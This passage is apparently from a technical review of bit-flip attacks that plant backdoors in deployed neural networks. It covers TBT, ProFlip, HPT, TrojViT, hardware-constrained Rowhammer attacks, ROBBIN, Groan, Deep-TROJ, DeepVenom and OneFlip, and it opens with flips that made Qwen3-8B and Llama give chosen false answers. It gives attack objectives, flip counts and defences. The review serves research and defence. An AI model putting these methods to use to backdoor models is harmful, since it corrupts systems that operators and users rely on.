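Guo and colleagues don't give the models' scores before the attack, so the table doesn't show how much the flips lowered them. Other runs suggest the drop can be considerable. It took 32 flips to make Qwen3-8B answer "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon", to which it had assigned much lower probabilities than to the plausible false answers. Its scores were then 16 to 24 points lower than with the plausible answers. When the search covered all of Llama's layers, four flips produced the false answers but reduced its arithmetic score to zero, despite the protection.

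The hardware evidence is limited. Guo and colleagues say they used Rowhammer to flip bits on a computer with older DDR3 memory and also tested a DDR4 module, but they report no separate results for these runs. The DDR3 machine had 8 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold a whole 8-billion-parameter model, which needs about 16 gigabytes in the 16-bit format. The flip counts are therefore best read as results of the software search.

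### Whether these attacks are backdoors

Researchers disagree about whether to call this kind of attack a backdoor. Gan and colleagues use "backdoor" in their title, and Shafahi and colleagues write that the chosen image gains a "backdoor" into the other class. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats this kind of poisoning separately from backdoors, and Dong and colleagues distinguish "sample-wise" flips from "backdoor-oriented" ones.

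The narrower usage reflects a difference in what the attacker gains. Khaddaj and colleagues define a backdoor attack by a trigger function, a systematic change that the attacker can apply to inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* requires more, that the secret key work on any input and for any output. An attacker who has prepared one photograph has neither ability. A success rate of 100% over 1,000 images means 1,000 separate attacks, each producing its own altered model, while a BadNets attacker reuses one model indefinitely.

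A broader definition comes from Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, who describe a game. The attacker picks a function f, and chance then picks an input x* from the ordinary distribution D. The attacker must produce a second function f* such that

P(f*(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε for x drawn from D, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*)

In this game x* itself is the trigger, so an attack on one unmodified input counts as a backdoor attack. x* must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it freely could hide a backdoor too easily. The experiments on randomly chosen images nearly meet this condition, but an attacker who selects airplane images that the network already classifies with low confidence does not.

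This broader usage seems more useful to a defender, since someone still chose the hidden condition, even if it is only one particular input. The boundary with ordinary backdoors is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Gan and colleagues' chosen sentence usually still got the false answer after being translated into German and back, so the attack also covers close rewordings. They suggest that an attacker could reword other sentences until the model represents them like the chosen one, which would make that representation a kind of trigger. Guo and colleagues did not test other wordings of their two questions, so it is unclear whether they changed the answer to a prompt or the fact stored in the model.

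A trigger search such as Neural Cleanse has as little to find when only one chosen input is affected as it does with the dropout backdoor. Christiano and colleagues analyse a defender who instead checks each input as it arrives. The defender collects the model's answers on a small random sample of ordinary inputs, uses them to predict the model's answer on the new input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the model's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. The samples will rarely include the altered answer, so they mostly reflect the model's normal behaviour.

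With unlimited computing power, this works almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way. For large neural networks d is very large, so the guarantee offers little direct protection.

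## The first backdoor installed by flipping bits

Targeted Bit Trojan (TBT) flips memory bits once to install a backdoor that works on any image carrying the trigger, whereas an attack that changes the answer on one chosen image has to be repeated for the next. Rakin and colleagues released TBT in 2019 and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2020. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) credits it as the first method for installing a backdoor in a model already in use.

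In its best-known result, flipping 84 of the 88 million weight bits in a ResNet-18 network made the network assign 92% of CIFAR-10 test images with the trigger to the target class. The same flips lowered accuracy on clean images by almost ten percentage points.

### What the attacker needs

TBT's attacker has white-box access and knows how the model encodes its weights. Rakin and colleagues defend this assumption by citing research in which attackers stole models through hardware leaks. The attacker also has some ordinary labelled images (128 for CIFAR-10, 896 for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and 768 for ImageNet), but has no training data and takes no part in training.

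| Question | BadNets | TBT |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker alter? | Training images and labels, and through them all the weights | Some of the target class's weights in the last layer |
| At what stage? | Before and during training | After deployment, in the computer's memory |
| With what knowledge? | Architecture, training data and procedure | Architecture, every weight and its place in memory, and a few test images |
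| What must be present at the input? | The trigger | The trigger |
| What could the defender inspect? | The returned weights, and the model's behaviour on clean inputs | The weights in memory and the running model's behaviour; the stored file stays clean |

### Choosing neurons and designing a patch

The attack on a single image by Bai, Wu and colleagues changes last-layer weights on features that are large for that image. In TBT, the attacker also designs the trigger, so they can make the chosen features large before changing any weights.

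The attacker first ranks the neurons that feed the last layer by the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight connecting each neuron to the target class K. This gradient measures how much the loss changes when the weight changes slightly. The attacker then selects the neurons with the largest gradients, positive or negative. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Rakin and colleagues selected between 10 and 188 of ResNet-18's 512 last-layer inputs.

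The trigger is a small square patch. The attacker adjusts its pixels to minimize

|g(patch) − 10|²

where g gives the outputs of the chosen neurons and 10 is a deliberately high target. The rest of the image is blank during this step, so one patch serves for every photograph.

Next, the attacker adjusts only the chosen weights, using gradient descent, to minimize

L(f(x), y) + L(f(x̂), K)

Here x is a clean image with true label y, x̂ is the same image with the patch, f is the model, and L is the classification loss. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images, and the second makes it classify patched images as the target class.

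Suppose, for illustration, that the patch drives each of 100 neurons to 10, while clean images drive them to 0.5 on average. Raising each neuron's weight to the target class by 0.02 adds 20 points to the target score of a patched image but only 1 point to that of a clean one, so the backdoor can work with little effect on clean images.

### Counting the flips

The attacker now has the original weights and the adjusted ones, both as 8-bit integers. The number of flips is the Hamming distance between them, the number of positions at which their bits differ:

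n_b = D(B, B̂)

where B holds the original bits and B̂ the new ones. Suppose one weight is 5 and training moves it to 44:

| Integer | Bits | Flips from 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 00000101 | 0 |
| 37 | 00100101 | 1 |
| 44 | 00101100 | 3 |

Stopping at 37 would have taken two fewer flips and might have worked nearly as well, but gradient descent doesn't take the number of flips into account. In one run, TBT changed 97 weights with 413 flips, or 4.3 per weight, slightly more than the roughly four it would take to overwrite each weight with random bits.

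### Results on three datasets

The success rate is the share of patched test images that the altered model assigns to the target class. It appears to include images already in that class, which make up a tenth of the total on CIFAR-10. Rakin and colleagues varied the number of weights, using bird as the target class and a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, or 9.76% of the image. The unaltered ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 91.9%.

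| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.70% | 79.54% |
| 24 | 84 | 91.93% | 82.28% |
| 48 | 173 | 89.45% | 81.80% |
| 97 | 413 | 93.23% | 89.09% |
| 145 | 623 | 93.41% | 89.38% |
| 188 | 803 | 95.62% | 89.23% |

The attack therefore needs only 84 flips but is easy to notice, and keeping the accuracy loss under three points takes about 400. The loss would also be easy to trace. TBT changes only the target class's weights, so any clean image whose answer changes must move into or out of that class. A defender who counted the model's answers by class would probably find too many images labelled "bird".

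With roughly the same number of flips, enlarging the patch from 8-by-8 to 11-by-11 also raised the success rate from 89.40% to 95.97% and clean accuracy from 77.24% to 90.56%.

Four target classes were hard to attack: cat, deer, frog and horse. With 150 weights changed, success for these ranged from 80.82% to 89.55%, compared with 99.20% for airplane. Rakin and colleagues suspected that the patch's position in the bottom right corner was the cause, since different classes may have their important features in different places. Moving the patch to the top left raised success for cat from 84.94% to 96.44%, and moving it to the centre raised success for deer from 89.55% to 98.27%. But position can't be the whole explanation, because frog was the easiest of the ten classes for a later attack, ProFlip, which used a patch of the same size in the original corner.

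On ImageNet, TBT changed 150 weights and used a patch covering 11.2% of the image. It succeeded 99.98% of the time, with a clean accuracy of 69.14%. That is a small loss, since the same researchers' *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) gives 69.8% for an unaltered ResNet-18. TBT did much worse on SVHN, where it succeeded 73.81% of the time and clean accuracy fell from 99.56% to 73.87%.

### TBT against BadNets

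Rakin and colleagues compared TBT with BadNets and with TrojanNN, an earlier attack that retrains part of a finished model. All three used the same patch area on a VGG-16 network. Each cell gives attack success first and clean accuracy second:

| Attack | Weights changed | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 150 | 93.15% / 86.34% | 73.81% / 73.87% |
| TrojanNN | 5,120 | 93.71% / 88.16% | 75.50% / 75.32% |
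| BadNets | 11 million | 99.80% / 87.91% | 99.98% / 98.95% |

BadNets is both more reliable and less damaging, as one would expect of an attacker who controls training. TBT's advantage is that it changes about 73,000 times fewer weights. (The paper puts the ratio at roughly 6 million, which doesn't fit its own table.)

The paper also ranks the attacks by a "stealthiness ratio":

SR = (clean accuracy + attack success − 100) / weights changed

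TBT scores 0.32 on SVHN and BadNets scores almost zero, although the model lost a quarter of its accuracy under TBT and less than one point under BadNets. The ratio measures how sparingly an attack changes weights, which matters a great deal to someone flipping bits, but it is a poor guide to whether a user would notice the attack.

### Defences against TBT

Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and similar defences normally examine a model before deployment, when TBT has not yet changed it. Running them continuously would take a lot of computation, and Rakin and colleagues conclude that TBT is practically immune to them. Their conclusion holds for checks made before the bits are flipped. Afterwards, the model has an ordinary patch backdoor, and they report no test of whether these defences would find it. Repeating a simple accuracy test on the running model would take much less computation and could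 expose the 84-flip version.

The paper also considers error-correcting memory and Intel's SGX, which isolates sensitive programs in protected memory, but cites attacks that got past both. The researchers then tried a different architecture, Network in Network, which averages its final outputs instead of using a fully connected last layer. The attack still succeeded 99% of the time, but clean accuracy dropped to 77%.

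Defenders can also exploit TBT's reliance on the last layer. *Aegis* (2023) adds exits at earlier layers, so that the network classifies many inputs before they reach the altered weights.

### ProFlip and the number of flips

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *ProFlip*, cut the number of flips by a factor of about 32 with two main changes. Their patch has to strongly activate the chosen neurons and also push the unaltered model towards the target class, so fewer flips are needed. They also used a search that changes one number at a time, whereas TBT adjusts many weights at once.

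The search gives each weight and bias a score:

fitness = |gradient| × largest allowed increase

It considers only numbers whose increase would help the attack, and never lets one exceed the largest value already in its layer. It first finds the most sensitive set of weights or biases anywhere in the network. Within that set, it takes the number with the highest fitness, tries about 20 values for it and keeps the best. It repeats this until the attack reaches the desired success rate, 94% in most runs. Chen and colleagues compared the results with TBT's:

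| Model | Flips (TBT → ProFlip) | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 413 → 12 | 93.2% → 97.9% | 89.1% → 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 557 → 16 | 93.5% → 94.8% | 86.1% → 88.1% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 565 → 20 | 73.8% → 94.5% | 73.9% → 95.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 568 → 19 | 99.9% → 97.4% | 69.1% → 68.3% |

The SVHN result suggests that TBT failed there because it changed the wrong part of the network. In both VGG-16 models, ProFlip's search selected biases in a convolutional layer to change, rather than parameters in the last layer.

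The 256 clean images in ProFlip's experiments came from the training set, although the attacker supposedly needs no training data. Images from elsewhere might work slightly less well.

### A trigger that people overlook

ProFlip kept TBT's conspicuous square patch as its trigger. In *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained a simple classifier on maps of the image regions that most influenced the model. The classifier distinguished TBT's patched ImageNet images from clean ones 98.0% of the time. Making the patch transparent hides it only partly and weakens the attack, reducing TBT's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 90.2% to 56.6%.

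Rakin and colleagues reported 79% success with a patch that changed each pixel by at most 0.2% of the maximum brightness. In an ordinary 8-bit image, that is about half a brightness step, so the 0.2% figure may be a misprint.

The Hardly Perceptible Trojan (HPT) spreads its trigger over the whole image. It changes each pixel's brightness by up to 4% of the full range and shifts the pixels by small, smoothly varying distances. The same changes apply to every image. HPT optimizes them together with the bit flips, using the method that Bai, Wu and colleagues had developed for attacking a single image.

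On ImageNet, HPT needed 10 flips to reach 95.2% success, and clean accuracy fell from 69.5% to 68.6%. On CIFAR-10, it needed 12 flips to reach 94.1%, with almost no loss of accuracy. SVHN was again difficult, and HPT reached 78.0% success after 26 flips.

To test how visible the changes were, Bai, Gao and colleagues showed 15 people 30 original pictures and the versions produced by five attacks. The participants scored each altered picture from 1 (very easy to tell from the original) to 5 (very hard). HPT averaged 4.0, TBT 1.0 and TBT with a transparent patch 2.4. HPT's success rate falls quickly as its trigger is made fainter. With brightness changes limited to 2%, only 35.5% of attempts succeeded.

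The faint trigger has other drawbacks. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours cut HPT's success from 94.1% to 64.3%, and clean accuracy from 94.7% to 89.9%. The trigger also almost certainly requires editing the image file, because it is a precise distortion of the whole picture, whereas an attacker could print a square patch and stick it on an object.

### Vision transformers

TBT and ProFlip target convolutional networks, which build their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles, often 16 by 16 pixels, and uses a calculation called attention to determine how much each tile's representation draws on every other tile. *TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) found that a trigger's position matters much more in a vision transformer than in a convolutional network. Two patches at different positions succeeded 89.6% and 94.7% of the time, and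 a trigger divided among well-chosen tiles succeeded 99.9% of the time.

TrojViT chooses the tiles by adding up, for each one, how strongly its pixels affect the loss for the target class. It then computes the trigger's pixels by minimizing

L(f(x̂), K) − λ Σ log(attention on the chosen tiles)

summed over the layers. The first term favours the target class, and the second makes the model draw more heavily on the tiles that carry the trigger. Finally, TrojViT adjusts weights in the last attention and classification layers, and drops any weight whose adjustment is below a threshold. Raising the threshold saves flips.

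Zheng and colleagues attacked DeiT-small, a transformer with 22 million weights, on ImageNet. The trigger covered nine of each image's 196 tiles, and the attacker had 384 test images.

| Attack | Flips | Attack success | Clean accuracy (79.47% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 1,650 | 94.69% | 68.96% |
| ProFlip | 1,380 | 95.87% | 70.54% |
| TrojViT, low threshold | 880 | 99.96% | 79.19% |
| TrojViT, high threshold | 345 | 99.64% | 79.12% |

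TrojViT preserves accuracy far better than the older attacks do on this model, but its 345 flips are many more than the 10 to 20 that HPT and ProFlip needed on convolutional networks. The comparison may be unfair to ProFlip, because its patch had no effect on the unaltered transformer, whereas Chen and colleagues reported considerable success on ResNet-18 before any flips.

Chen and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues propose similar defences, which store the most sensitive set of weights as several smaller matrices and multiply them together when needed. This cut TrojViT's success rate on DeiT-small to 75.31%. Against ProFlip on ImageNet, it cut the success rate from 94.3% to 67.1% and raised the number of bit flips from 15 to 127. The ProFlip test assumed that the attacker would target other weights, so it doesn't show what would happen if the attacker targeted the smaller matrices.

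### How much the flips contribute

These later attacks need few flips partly because their triggers already fool the unaltered model:

| Attack and model | Success without flips | Success with flips |
|---|---|---|
| ProFlip, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.96% | 97.9% |
| ProFlip, CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.63% | 94.8% |
| ProFlip, ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 44.22% | 94.3% |
| HPT, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.9% | 94.1% |
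| HPT, ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70.5% | 95.2% |
| TrojViT, ImageNet, DeiT-small | 31.23% | 99.96% |

On CIFAR-10, HPT's 12 flips add about three points to what the trigger achieves alone. An attacker who knows the weights and can edit the input would hardly need to flip any bits there, since the trigger exploits a weakness much like the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found in untampered models. The flips matter much more on ImageNet. Flip counts are therefore hard to compare between attacks unless each paper also reports how well the trigger works without them.

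### Flips on demand

All four attacks assume that the attacker can flip any chosen bit. Rakin and colleagues argue that an attacker who has mapped a computer's memory can do this, and cite earlier work on Rowhammer. They changed TBT's weights in software and report no test on real memory. They did demonstrate a different attack, which needs no trigger, on a computer with DDR3 memory. In that paper, *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020), 27 flips made a network label every hen as a goose.

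The attacker must choose the bits carefully. *Bit-Flip Attack* reduced a ResNet-18 to random guessing with 13 chosen flips, while 100 random flips lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. A backdoor requires even more precision because it must leave the model's answers on clean inputs intact.

Even a small number of flips can be infeasible if they are too close together in memory. Dong and colleagues pointed out a limit of one flip per 4 kilobytes. ProFlip's 12 flips on CIFAR-10 exceed it because they fall in two numbers, five in one and seven in the other. HPT's flips all fall in the last layer, which takes up only about 5 kilobytes in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The attacker also has to reach the weights. *Tossing in the Dark* points out that earlier attacks of this kind worked only if the attacker shared the whole model through memory, which it describes as less realistic.

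In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) checked TBT against memory chips in which only a small fraction of cells could flip. Their version for ResNet-18 required 95 flips and succeeded 88.82% of the time in software. Only one of those flips could be made on the chip, and the success rate fell to 48.12%. On four other networks, which required 44 to 553 flips, again only one could be made, and the success rate fell below 10%.

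## What real memory chips allow

TBT failed on real memory because its flips were too close together. Computers divide memory into blocks called pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. A page holds 32,768 bits, or 4,096 weights of 8 bits each, enough for the whole last layer of a small CIFAR-10 network. TBT alters only that layer, so all 210 flips it chose for a ResNet-32 fell in a single page. The attacker would need a page of memory with a flippable cell at each of those 210 positions.

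### A survey of flippable cells

Tol and colleagues searched 128 megabytes of DDR3 memory and found 381,962 cells that Rowhammer could flip. That is 0.036% of the cells, or about 12 per page. Each cell flips in only one direction, and about half go from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0, so an attacker can flip a particular bit only if it sits in a cell that flips in the needed direction. According to *Tossing in the Dark*, a cell's direction can change when the computer restarts, because the hardware scrambles stored data differently each time.

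The number of flippable memory cells per page varies widely between chips. In published data for 14 DDR3 chips, the averages ranged from 1.05 to 28.77. Tol and colleagues measured averages from 2.04 to 109.48 on six newer DDR4 chips, even though DDR4 has built-in protection against Rowhammer. The positions of the flippable cells also differ from chip to chip, so an attacker has to map the victim's own memory. Mapping 128 megabytes took 94 minutes.

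### One flip in a page, or several

The paper estimates the odds for pages with 34 flippable cells each, scattered at random. Any given position in a page is then flippable with a probability of 34 in 32,768, or about 1 in 964. The 128 megabytes contain 32,768 pages, so about 34 of them should have a flippable cell where the attacker needs one. If the attacker needs two particular flips in the same page, the probability that a given page offers both is

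(34 / 32,768) × (33 / 32,767) ≈ 1 in 957,000

and a search of all the pages will probably find none.

| Flips needed in one page | Chance that a given page fits | Expected number of fitting pages | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 964 | 34 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 1 in 957,000 | 0.034 | 3% |
| 3 | 1 in 980 million | 0.00003 | 0.003% |

Flipping one bit in each of ten pages is much easier than flipping two bits in the same page, because each of the ten pages needs only one match and has about 34 candidates.

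Even these odds look too favourable to the attacker. The figure of 34 seems to come from a single page. The measured average is 12, which lowers the chance of finding two flips together to about 0.4%. The calculation also ignores the direction of the flips, and requiring the right direction roughly halves the chance of a match for each flip. On the least vulnerable DDR3 chip, which has about one flippable cell per page, a search of this size would find a cell with the right position and direction for a single flip only about 40% of the time, so the attacker would have to map more memory.

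### Spreading the flips out

Tol and colleagues therefore designed an attack that needs at most one flip per page. It adjusts the weights and the trigger together to reduce

(1 − α) × L(f(x), y) + α × L(f(x̂), t)

TBT uses one loss for clean images x with labels y and another for triggered images x̂ with target class t. The number α, set to 0.5, balances clean accuracy against attack success. Two restrictions make the result fit the hardware.

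Because of the first restriction, the method spreads its changes across the network. It divides the weights into as many groups as there are flips to make, with each group at least a page long, and changes the weight with the largest gradient in each group.

The second constraint allows only one flipped bit per weight. When training changes several bits of a weight, the method keeps only the change to the most significant of those bits, so a weight that would move from 5 to 44 moves to 37 instead. This rounding sharply increases the loss, so the method alternates between rounding and further training until the loss settles.

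Each results cell in the table gives attack success first and clean accuracy second. Attack success is the share of triggered test images that the model misclassifies as the target class. The software column shows results if every bit flip works, and the memory column shows results within the chip's limits.

| Model | Accuracy before | Flips | In software | With the memory's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
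| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.78% | 10 | 94.62% / 91.24% | 92.67% / 89.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 92.62% | 95 | 91.46% / 91.77% | 89.58% / 89.56% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.10% | 99 | 95.26% / 92.95% | 93.30% / 90.71% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 73.31% | 1,463 | 72.92% / 70.28% | 71.42% / 68.59% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 1,475 | 98.22% / 70.64% | 96.20% / 68.94% |

The best case is ResNet-20, where the attack flips 10 of 2.2 million bits. Tol and colleagues carried out the attack on a real computer and describe it as the first complete backdoor injection of this kind on hardware. Their introduction gives the software figures for the hardware run, but the abstract and the results table give lower ones. The ImageNet models needed almost 1,500 flips, and ResNet-50 lost more than seven points of accuracy.

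The one-bit rule was essential. Without it, the attack on ResNet-18 needed only 42 flips and succeeded 99.90% of the time in software, but the memory allowed 11 of those flips, and success fell to 0.36%.

### Unintended flips

Rowhammer also flips bits the attacker didn't choose. On DDR4, Tol and colleagues got about four extra flips in each targeted page, and considered them nearly harmless because one flip can change a quantized weight by only a limited amount. But the extra flips are probably why accuracy and attack success were both about two points lower in hardware than in software.

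Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, treat the unintended flips as part of the attack. Their attacker has white-box access, runs a program on the same machine as the model and maps the memory chip in advance. The attack therefore suits a service that stays on one machine for a long time. The search applies all the flips that a page of memory would produce to a software copy of the model, and measures both attack success and clean accuracy. It accepts the page only if success rises and accuracy stays above a set limit. A version of the search that ignored the unintended flips could not get past 50% success without losing accuracy.

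The researchers tested one DDR4 module from each of three manufacturers. They examined about 262,000 pages on each module and found flippable cells in 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of the pages. Despite these differences, the attack on CIFAR-10 models had a success rate near or above 90% on all three modules, and clean accuracy stayed above 83%.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
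| ResNet-20, 8-bit | 90.73% | 85.4% on average |
| ResNet-20, 32-bit | 90.21% | about 85% |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | 93.56% | about 91.4% on average |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | 93.34% | above 85% |

A five-point drop in accuracy is hard to hide from anyone who tests the running model. On 1,000 labelled images, the intact 8-bit ResNet-20 would make about 93 errors and the altered one about 146, and chance would seldom change either count by more than 20. A test on 100 images could miss the difference, since the expected counts would be about 9 and 15. The attack on the 8-bit VGG-16 is harder to detect than the one on ResNet-20, because it raises the number of errors per 1,000 images only from about 64 to 86.

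The test has to use the copy of the model in memory, because an auditor who reloads the model from disk will examine a clean copy. Many services never collect labelled examples once a model is running, so their operators might notice nothing. Roy and colleagues leave detection by live monitoring to future work.

Much of this attack's success comes from the trigger alone. On ResNet-20, the trigger fooled the unaltered model 62% of the time in the 8-bit version and 49% in the 32-bit version. Flipping bits on one of the memory modules raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

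Roy and colleagues also reran earlier attacks on the same three modules. The attack by Tol and colleagues succeeded about 63% of the time on VGG-16, compared with 90.85% in the original paper. On one module it flipped 3,409 bits, although it had targeted only 112 pages. On ResNet-20 it succeeded 83.1% to 87.0% of the time, but clean accuracy averaged 80.4%. The ResNet-20 comparison is less informative because the rerun altered 45 to 50 pages, while the original needed only 10 flips. A single-flip attack by Li and colleagues also performed worse, and in the worst case it left VGG-16 with a clean accuracy of 52.5%.

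These results weaken the case for measuring an attack's difficulty by its number of flips. ROBBIN made 70 to 86 flips in the 8-bit ResNet-20, many more than the 10 in the earlier attack, but most of them took the attacker no extra effort because they happened along with other flips in the same page. The attacker has to find a set of pages whose flips help the attack more than they hurt it.

In a larger test, on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time and lowered accuracy from 88.8% to 84.9%. Tol and colleagues report 76.13% accuracy for an unaltered ResNet-50, so the two papers probably measured accuracy differently.

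### A model with a private part

All these attackers know every weight. In practice, a company may build on a published network and keep its own additions secret. In *Tossing in the Dark*, the published part is the encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and the private part is the decoder, which turns those features into an answer. The paper's attack, Groan, flips bits only in the encoder. The attacker knows the encoder's weights and shares the in-memory copy of its file with the victim, but can learn about the decoder only by submitting images and reading the predicted labels.

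The attacker uses those labels to train a substitute for the decoder, with 3,000 queries for CIFAR-10 models and 15,000 for ImageNet models. The first queries are random images. Later ones are images that are hard for the substitute to classify, since these show most clearly where the real decoder's boundaries between classes are. With random queries alone, the attack succeeded only 54% to 67% of the time on three CIFAR-10 models and reduced their clean accuracy to between 61% and 77%.

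Groan then searches for a trigger and a set of flips that work on the substitute, limited to bits the chip can flip and at most one per page. Changes to the encoder affect everything after it, so the search has to protect clean accuracy more carefully than an attack on the last layer does. It therefore adjusts the balance between accuracy and attack success as it runs. When the researchers held this balance constant, the search stalled after one or two flips because more flips lowered accuracy too much, and the attack success rate never exceeded 2.23%. This low rate also suggests that the trigger achieves little by itself here.

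| Model | Flips | Attack success | Clean accuracy (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 11 | 89.27% | 87.70% → 86.74% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 20 | 93.13% | 88.14% → 83.50% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 14 | 91.44% | 88.35% → 84.51% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 27 | 84.67% | 76.03% → 72.53% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 85 | 89.37% | 78.89% → 76.63% |
| ImageNet, ViT-H | 136 | 91.60% | 79.93% → 76.04% |

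All the hardware tests used one DDR4 module, on which the researchers had found 80,048 flippable bits. The attack also depends on the victim leaving the encoder exactly as published. This is common with very large encoders because they are expensive to retrain, but if the victim fine-tuned the encoder, its weights would no longer match the attacker's copy. The thousands of queries might also attract attention, particularly if the service charges for them.

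### Corrupting the address table

An operating system keeps a page table, which records where in memory each page of a program's data is. If a bit flip changes an entry, the program reads its data from the wrong place. *Deep-TROJ* (Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this to make a model read one block of its own weights in place of another, without changing the weights themselves.

The attacker cannot set a weight to any desired value this way, because every replacement block must already exist in the model. The search first picks the five blocks with the greatest influence on the attack, usually in the last few layers, and adjusts them and the trigger freely. While it does so, it adds a penalty for each adjusted block:

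penalty = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to any existing block)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, so the penalty pushes each adjusted block towards one already in the model. The search then replaces the adjusted block with the most similar existing one.

With five address changes, the attack succeeded 99.07% of the time on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, and clean accuracy fell from 92.41% to 92.27%. On nine ImageNet models, it succeeded at least 99.52% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most 0.63 points. The trigger covered 14.06% of each CIFAR-10 image, more than in TBT. With a trigger about the size of TBT's, the attack succeeded 95.16% of the time on ResNet-20.

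These results come from simulations with assumptions that favor the attacker, who has white-box access and uses the full training set for CIFAR-10 models. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier research as evidence that attackers can corrupt page tables, but they report no hardware tests of their own.

They also compare their five address changes with TBT's 413 bit flips and ProFlip's 12, although changing one address can take several flips. They assume 16-bit addresses, and two unrelated ones differ in eight bits on average, so five changes might take about 40 flips. The block size is a more serious problem. Each simulated block contains 128 weights, but an ordinary 4-kilobyte page contains 4,096 8-bit weights. A corrupted entry would therefore normally replace 32 times as many weights as in the simulation, and the loss of accuracy could be much larger.

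### Flipping bits during fine-tuning

Restarting a model from a clean file removes all the backdoors described so far in this section. An attack during training can last longer, because the user saves the altered weights as part of the finished model. Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) proposed flipping bits in a network's intermediate outputs while it trains. *DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2024) flips bits in the weights instead.

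The victim downloads a clean public model, replaces its last layer and fine-tunes the whole network on clean data. The attacker runs a program on the same machine, knows the public model and the new task, and has about 5% of the victim's data. The attacker doesn't know the new last layer or the training settings, and can only roughly follow the victim's progress.

Since the weights keep changing, the attacker tests bit flips on five local copies of the model and chooses ones that work on all of them. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so some bits of a 32-bit weight nearly always keep their value. These include the three lowest exponent bits, and flipping one of them changes the weight enough to affect the model's behavior without breaking the model.

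Further training gradually erases the effect of the flips, so the attacker flips a few more bits whenever the rehearsal shows the backdoor weakening. The first round uses the most flips, and later rounds often need only one or two.

| Model and new task | Flips | Success, trigger alone | Success with flips | Clean accuracy (without attack → with) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, German traffic signs | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% | 99.8% → 99.8% |
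| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% | 80.3% → 80.2% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% | 92.1% → 92.1% |
| ResNet-50, satellite images | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% | 98.4% → 98.3% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% | 85.8% → 85.5% |

This attack reduces accuracy less than ROBBIN and Groan do, probably because the rest of the fine-tuning repairs most of the damage. The backdoor also survived additional training on clean data. Ten more passes on CIFAR-10, or one on CIFAR-100, lowered its success rate by no more than 1.3 points.

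The attack's success rate depends on how closely the attacker's rehearsal resembles the victim's training. When the two used different training algorithms and learning rates, the rate fell to 58.0% on SVHN but stayed above 87% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker had only 1% of the victim's data, it fell to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and 40.2% on CIFAR-100. The hardware attack also requires the victim to train on an ordinary processor. Cai and colleagues only simulated bit flips in a graphics processor's memory.

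A defender has more to examine here than after an attack on a running model, because the backdoor is in the saved file. Comparing that file with the public model would reveal little, since fine-tuning changes every weight. Cai and colleagues tried keeping each weight within its layer's original range during training, which reduced the attack's success rate to 17.7% on the traffic signs and 61.7% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who knew about the limit and included it when preparing the attack got back above 91% on both, but needed about three times as many flips.

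## Installing a backdoor with one flipped bit

An attacker who can install a backdoor with one bit flip doesn't have to find several suitable memory cells close together. Li and colleagues presented such an attack, OneFlip, at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. It works on full-precision models, which store each weight in 32 bits. The attacker has white-box access to the model and 1,024 ordinary images, runs a program on the same machine, and can add a trigger to the model's inputs.

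### Which bits can carry a backdoor

OneFlip alters one weight in the last layer, where each weight connects one neuron to the score of one class. These weights usually lie between −1 and 1. The attacker wants to make one of them large enough for a trigger to work, but not so large that the model misclassifies clean images.

Li and colleagues first tested how large the changed weight could be. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they set each last-layer weight in turn to 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and imitated a trigger by raising the connected neuron's output to 2. Many weights gave a high success rate and hardly affected clean accuracy at values up to 30, but noticeably fewer did at 40.

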